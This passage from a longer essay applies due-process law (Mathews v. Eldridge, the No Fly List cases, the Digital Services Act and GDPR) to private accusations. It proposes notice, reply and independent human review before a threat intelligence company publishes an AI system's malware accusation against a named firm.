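American courts decide how much process someone is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. A court weighs the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost of extra safeguards. It also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much those safeguards would help. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop the payments without an evidentiary hearing first, though a claimant could still win full back payment at a later hearing.

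A correction cannot repair a reputation the way back payments make up for lost benefits. Even if Koi had sent its correction to everyone who read the report, some of them might already have chosen another videoconferencing service. A hearing after publication is therefore worth much less to a company like MeetingTV than a later hearing is to someone claiming benefits.

*Mathews* binds governments, not private companies, so Koi broke no constitutional rule by failing to write to MeetingTV. A private accuser can still use the *Mathews* test to decide whether getting better evidence from the accused first would be worthwhile. The cost rule doesn't cover that decision, because it only determines whether the existing evidence is strong enough.

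### Thirteen passengers

The US government's No Fly List bars people from flights to, from or over the United States, and for years the government wouldn't tell people whether they were on it. In *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), usually called *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen Americans challenged this secrecy in a federal court in Oregon. Ayman Latif, a former Marine, couldn't fly home from Egypt for the evaluations that his disability benefits depended on, and lost $899 a month. Raymond Knaeble, an army veteran, lost a job offer in Qatar because he couldn't fly home from Colombia for a medical examination. His journey home took 12 days. The government didn't contest these accounts for the purposes of the ruling.

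Each of the thirteen had complained through the official redress programme and received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. They had to guess what the government suspected and which documents might disprove it. Judge Anna Brown thought this especially dangerous because officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list someone. With such a low standard and evidence from only one side, "simple factual errors" could go uncorrected even if the passenger could easily explain them. Going to court didn't solve the problem, because judges would see the same one-sided file and ask only whether it supported a reasonable suspicion.

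Brown cited the case of a woman named Ibrahim, whom an official mistakenly put on the list in 2004 although she posed no threat. The government soon took her off it, but nobody discovered the original mistake until 2013. In the meantime, officials revoked her student visa and refused her another, and someone wrote "Terrorist" by hand on the refusal letter.

Brown ruled that the redress programme violated due process, while accepting that the government had a compelling interest in fighting terrorism. The government had to tell the thirteen passengers whether they were on the list and why, and consider their evidence. It could summarise secret material or show it to a lawyer with security clearance. Brown gave their reputations less weight than their ability to travel, because only people near the check-in desk would see an airline turn someone away. That reasoning implies a stronger case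 for a hearing when anyone can read the accusation.

The government changed the programme in 2015, so passengers on the No Fly List can now learn that they are on it, ask for reasons and reply. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), some of the same plaintiffs asked for a live hearing and for proof by clear and convincing evidence. The court refused both, but held that the government must normally disclose all its reasons and the evidence behind them. It may withhold a reason only if the reason is classified and truly affects national security, and no compromise, such as a summary, would be safe.

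Complaining can get a person removed from a watchlist. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, covers 289 complaints from people who were on the government's wider terrorist watchlist or whom officials had confused with someone on it. Officials removed 88 of these people and found that another 21 had never been on the list. Some of the 88 may have been correctly listed at first.

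Someone can also be taken off a list without learning why they were on it. Yonas Fikre was stranded abroad for four years, according to Jenner & Block, the law firm that represented him. After years of litigation, the FBI took him off the No Fly List without explanation and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The government said this ended the case, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Fikre couldn't correct an error that nobody had described to him. Immich's developers were in much the same position when Google cleared their site and then flagged it again.

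An appeal can also remove someone from one list but leave them on another. In *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), the D.C. Circuit explained that a court order removing someone from the No Fly List doesn't automatically remove them from the watchlist that the No Fly List depends on. A private accuser can avoid this by letting one appeal settle every label that relies on the same evidence.

### Arguing with a computer

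A hearing achieves little if the person running it assumes the computer is right. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) raised this problem when American states were automating welfare decisions. Colorado's software included a question about whether food stamp applicants were beggars, and it may have applied illegal income limits to breast cancer patients. It kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step (an audit trail), so applicants couldn't show where it had gone wrong.

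Citron proposes that agencies keep audit trails and train hearing officers to recognise automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. Officers would also have to explain in writing which of the computer's findings they relied on. The same requirements should apply when an AI system accuses someone. The audit trail should include the files and logs the system examined as well as its explanation, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for a mistake.

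Citron also argues that *Mathews* is a poor fit for automated decisions. Suppose a false flag cost Harrow Freight $20,000, and an expert would charge $50,000 to find out why the detector raised it. The investigation looks too expensive for that case alone, but if the same fault would do as much damage to each of 100 other companies, finding it would prevent $2 million of harm. An operator should therefore ask how many other cases a fault could affect before rejecting a costly appeal.

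### What platforms owe their users

*The Santa Clara Principles*, a voluntary code written by Access Now, EFF and twelve other groups, apply similar ideas to online platforms. A platform should tell a user which content broke which rule, how it found the content and how to appeal. Someone who took no part in the original decision should review the appeal, consider new information and give reasons.

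The code lets platforms skip notice in some cases, such as spam, phishing and malware, as long as they publish these exceptions. This spares them from writing to millions of spam accounts, but it assumes that the accusation is correct. If a platform mistakes Ines's phone listings for phishing, she also gets no notice.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires many of these protections. Under Article 17, a service that removes a user's content or suspends their account must normally explain which facts it relied on and whether it used automation. Article 20 gives users of all but the smallest platforms at least six months to complain, and a platform can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

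Users win many of these disputes. Platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested with them, according to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). One outside body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the 1,500 decisions it had ruled on, according to *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (Jahangir).

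Neither figure is an error rate for platforms, because users who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 sellers as scammers, 500 appeal and 150 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, the platform made at least 150 mistakes, but it may have made hundreds more among the 9,500 sellers who didn't appeal. It could estimate how many by having staff re-examine a random sample of those 9,500 suspensions.

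Outside review also depends on the platform's cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It says that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't supply the content it needs to review the decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, likewise find that limited participation and information-sharing hold the system back. Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre and so has an interest in promoting the system, stresses in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that the law requires these bodies to be "impartial and independent". But even an impartial reviewer can't judge evidence that the platform doesn't supply.

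Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Explicit consent is one exception, but even a person who has consented can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

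The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores. If marketplaces close Ines's accounts whenever her score is high, the seller has largely made the decision. But the GDPR protects people, not companies, and the Digital Services Act mainly gives these appeal rights to a service's own users. A threat intelligence company that accuses a company that doesn't use its service, such as Harrow Freight, can therefore fall outside both laws.

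### An independent body for cyberattacks

No body like the Appeals Centre reviews accusations about cyberattacks. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation to investigate attacks by governments and publish its evidence. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, proposed a consortium of experts that would exclude governments. Neither proposal has produced a body that accusers routinely submit their findings to.

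The obstacles are largely political. Governments that resist publishing their evidence are unlikely to give it to outsiders, so a body that excludes governments may lack their intelligence. Including them may give a suspect's allies a say in the verdict. The body also couldn't force a suspect to hand over its records.

A body with a narrower job would face fewer of these obstacles. At the request of an accused company, it could check whether the evidence behind a published report supports the report's claims. That company would have a strong reason to cooperate, and the reviewers wouldn't need to decide which government had ordered an attack. In MeetingTV's case, they could have started with the disputed extension. Security companies could agree in their customer contracts to take part in these reviews and publish the results.

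### Five working days for Harrow Freight

Until such a body exists, the accuser has to provide the hearing itself. Suppose an AI system at a threat intelligence company concludes that Harrow Freight distributes malware, and the company plans to publish this. The company should first save copies of the malicious file and any traffic records, then release the file's fingerprint without naming Harrow Freight, so that others can block the file.

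Next, the threat intelligence company writes to Harrow Freight at an address from an official register, since intruders may be reading the email on Harrow Freight's own server. The company quotes the sentences it plans to publish and explains where the domain appears in the file, when any traffic occurred and which conclusions came from software. It also explains what evidence would change its mind, such as server records showing a break-in. With only a vague request for comment, Harrow Freight would have to guess at the case against it, as the thirteen passengers did.

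Harrow Freight gets five working days to reply, or longer if it needs time to get a particular record. The US District Court for the District of Oregon discusses a case in which security officials gave pilots 15 days to answer a claim that they were a threat. Five days is a compromise, because attackers can move to new servers within days, but a small company may need that long just to find the person who runs its website.

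A reviewer who didn't help build the case then compares the reply with the original evidence. This person must have the authority to overrule the AI system and stop publication, even if the marketing department has already announced the report. If the server records confirm a break-in, the report can describe a compromised server without naming the company.

If Harrow Freight doesn't reply, its silence is very weak evidence of guilt. An unexpected email about malware looks a lot like a scam, and many innocent companies would ignore it. Suppose 60% of guilty companies and 50% of innocent ones don't answer. Silence would then raise an 80% probability of guilt to only about 83%.

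If the reviewer approves the accusation, the report should state how likely it is to be true, how good the evidence is and what Harrow Freight said in its defence. The threat intelligence company should also record everyone it sends the accusation to, so that if it later finds a mistake, it can send them the correction, the reason for it and whatever their software needs to remove the entry.

### Reasons not to ask first

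Waiting for a reply does harm when the accusation is true. Suppose a threat intelligence company has 100 accusations ready to publish, of which ten are false, and replies from the accused would expose six of the ten. If each false accusation does 20 units of harm, asking first prevents 120 units. Asking is worthwhile if the delay does less than about 1.3 units of harm for each of the 90 true accusations. That is plausible if the company has already released the file's fingerprint, because it is holding back only a name. Holding back the fingerprint as well could easily do more harm than the hearing prevents.

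This calculation leaves out attackers who persuade the reviewer to drop a true accusation. The reviewer can reduce that risk by asking for verifiable records and giving little weight to denials without evidence.

Notice can also warn a real attacker, and GAO reports that the US government hides people's watchlist status partly for this reason. But the accuser has already saved its evidence, and a public report would warn the attacker anyway, so notice only warns them a few days earlier. If the police are about to seize a server, the accuser should delay both the notice and the report.

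If evidence would expose its source, a private accuser can adapt the rule in *Kashem* and withhold the evidence only if disclosing it would do serious harm and no summary would be safe. The accuser could also let an independent lawyer examine the evidence for the accused under a promise of secrecy. PCLOB (2025), a US government board that oversees privacy and civil liberties, recommended studying whether lawyers with security clearance could represent people who challenge their place on the watchlist. If no such arrangement is possible, a private accuser can still warn people about the file without naming the accused.

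Reviewers may approve whatever the system recommends, particularly if they are busy. If 95% of the system's accusations are correct, 200 of them should include about ten false ones, so a reviewer who approves all 200 has almost certainly missed some. An operator can test for this by mixing in old accusations it knows to be false and counting how many the reviewer catches. It should also check that reviewers read the accused's replies. In 2007 KindHearts, a charity that US officials suspected of supporting Hamas, sent them 1,369 pages of evidence, which they misplaced.

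Requiring five days and a senior reviewer for every moderation decision would be impractical. Most decisions concern a post or an account that the platform can restore, so it can send an automatic notice and hear appeals afterwards. Few involve publicly naming someone as a criminal. When a company writes a report about a suspect, it has time to contact the suspect before publishing it.

### When notice can come afterwards

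American courts have usually expected some notice even in terrorism cases, but have been flexible about its timing. In 2001 an appeals court ruled that the State Department must warn groups before designating them as foreign terrorist organisations, unless it can show in a particular case that it needs to wait. Officials later froze the assets of the charity Al Haramain without warning. The Ninth Circuit held that they should have given the charity a timely statement of their reasons, unless national security prevented it.

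A private accuser can reasonably act before hearing from the accused if the step is quiet, brief and easy to reverse, such as blocking a domain on its own network for a day. A later hearing can repair most of the harm, as back payment can for someone who has lost benefits. The accuser can also act first if waiting would expose someone to serious harm that a warning would prevent. If a marketplace sees a customer about to send their savings to a suspected scammer, it should warn the customer immediately and contact the seller afterwards. When a platform reports a user to the police, it may have to let the police decide when the user can be told.

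In the first two cases, the accuser should notify the accused within about a day of the block or warning, which should expire unless a reviewer considers the accused's reply and renews it. If the accuser withholds notice to protect an investigation, it should set a date to reconsider, because otherwise it may never notify the accused.

An emergency justifies a warning about the danger but rarely an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing. If Harrow Freight's website is infecting visitors' computers, the accuser can warn visitors straight away and ask the company about its role afterwards.
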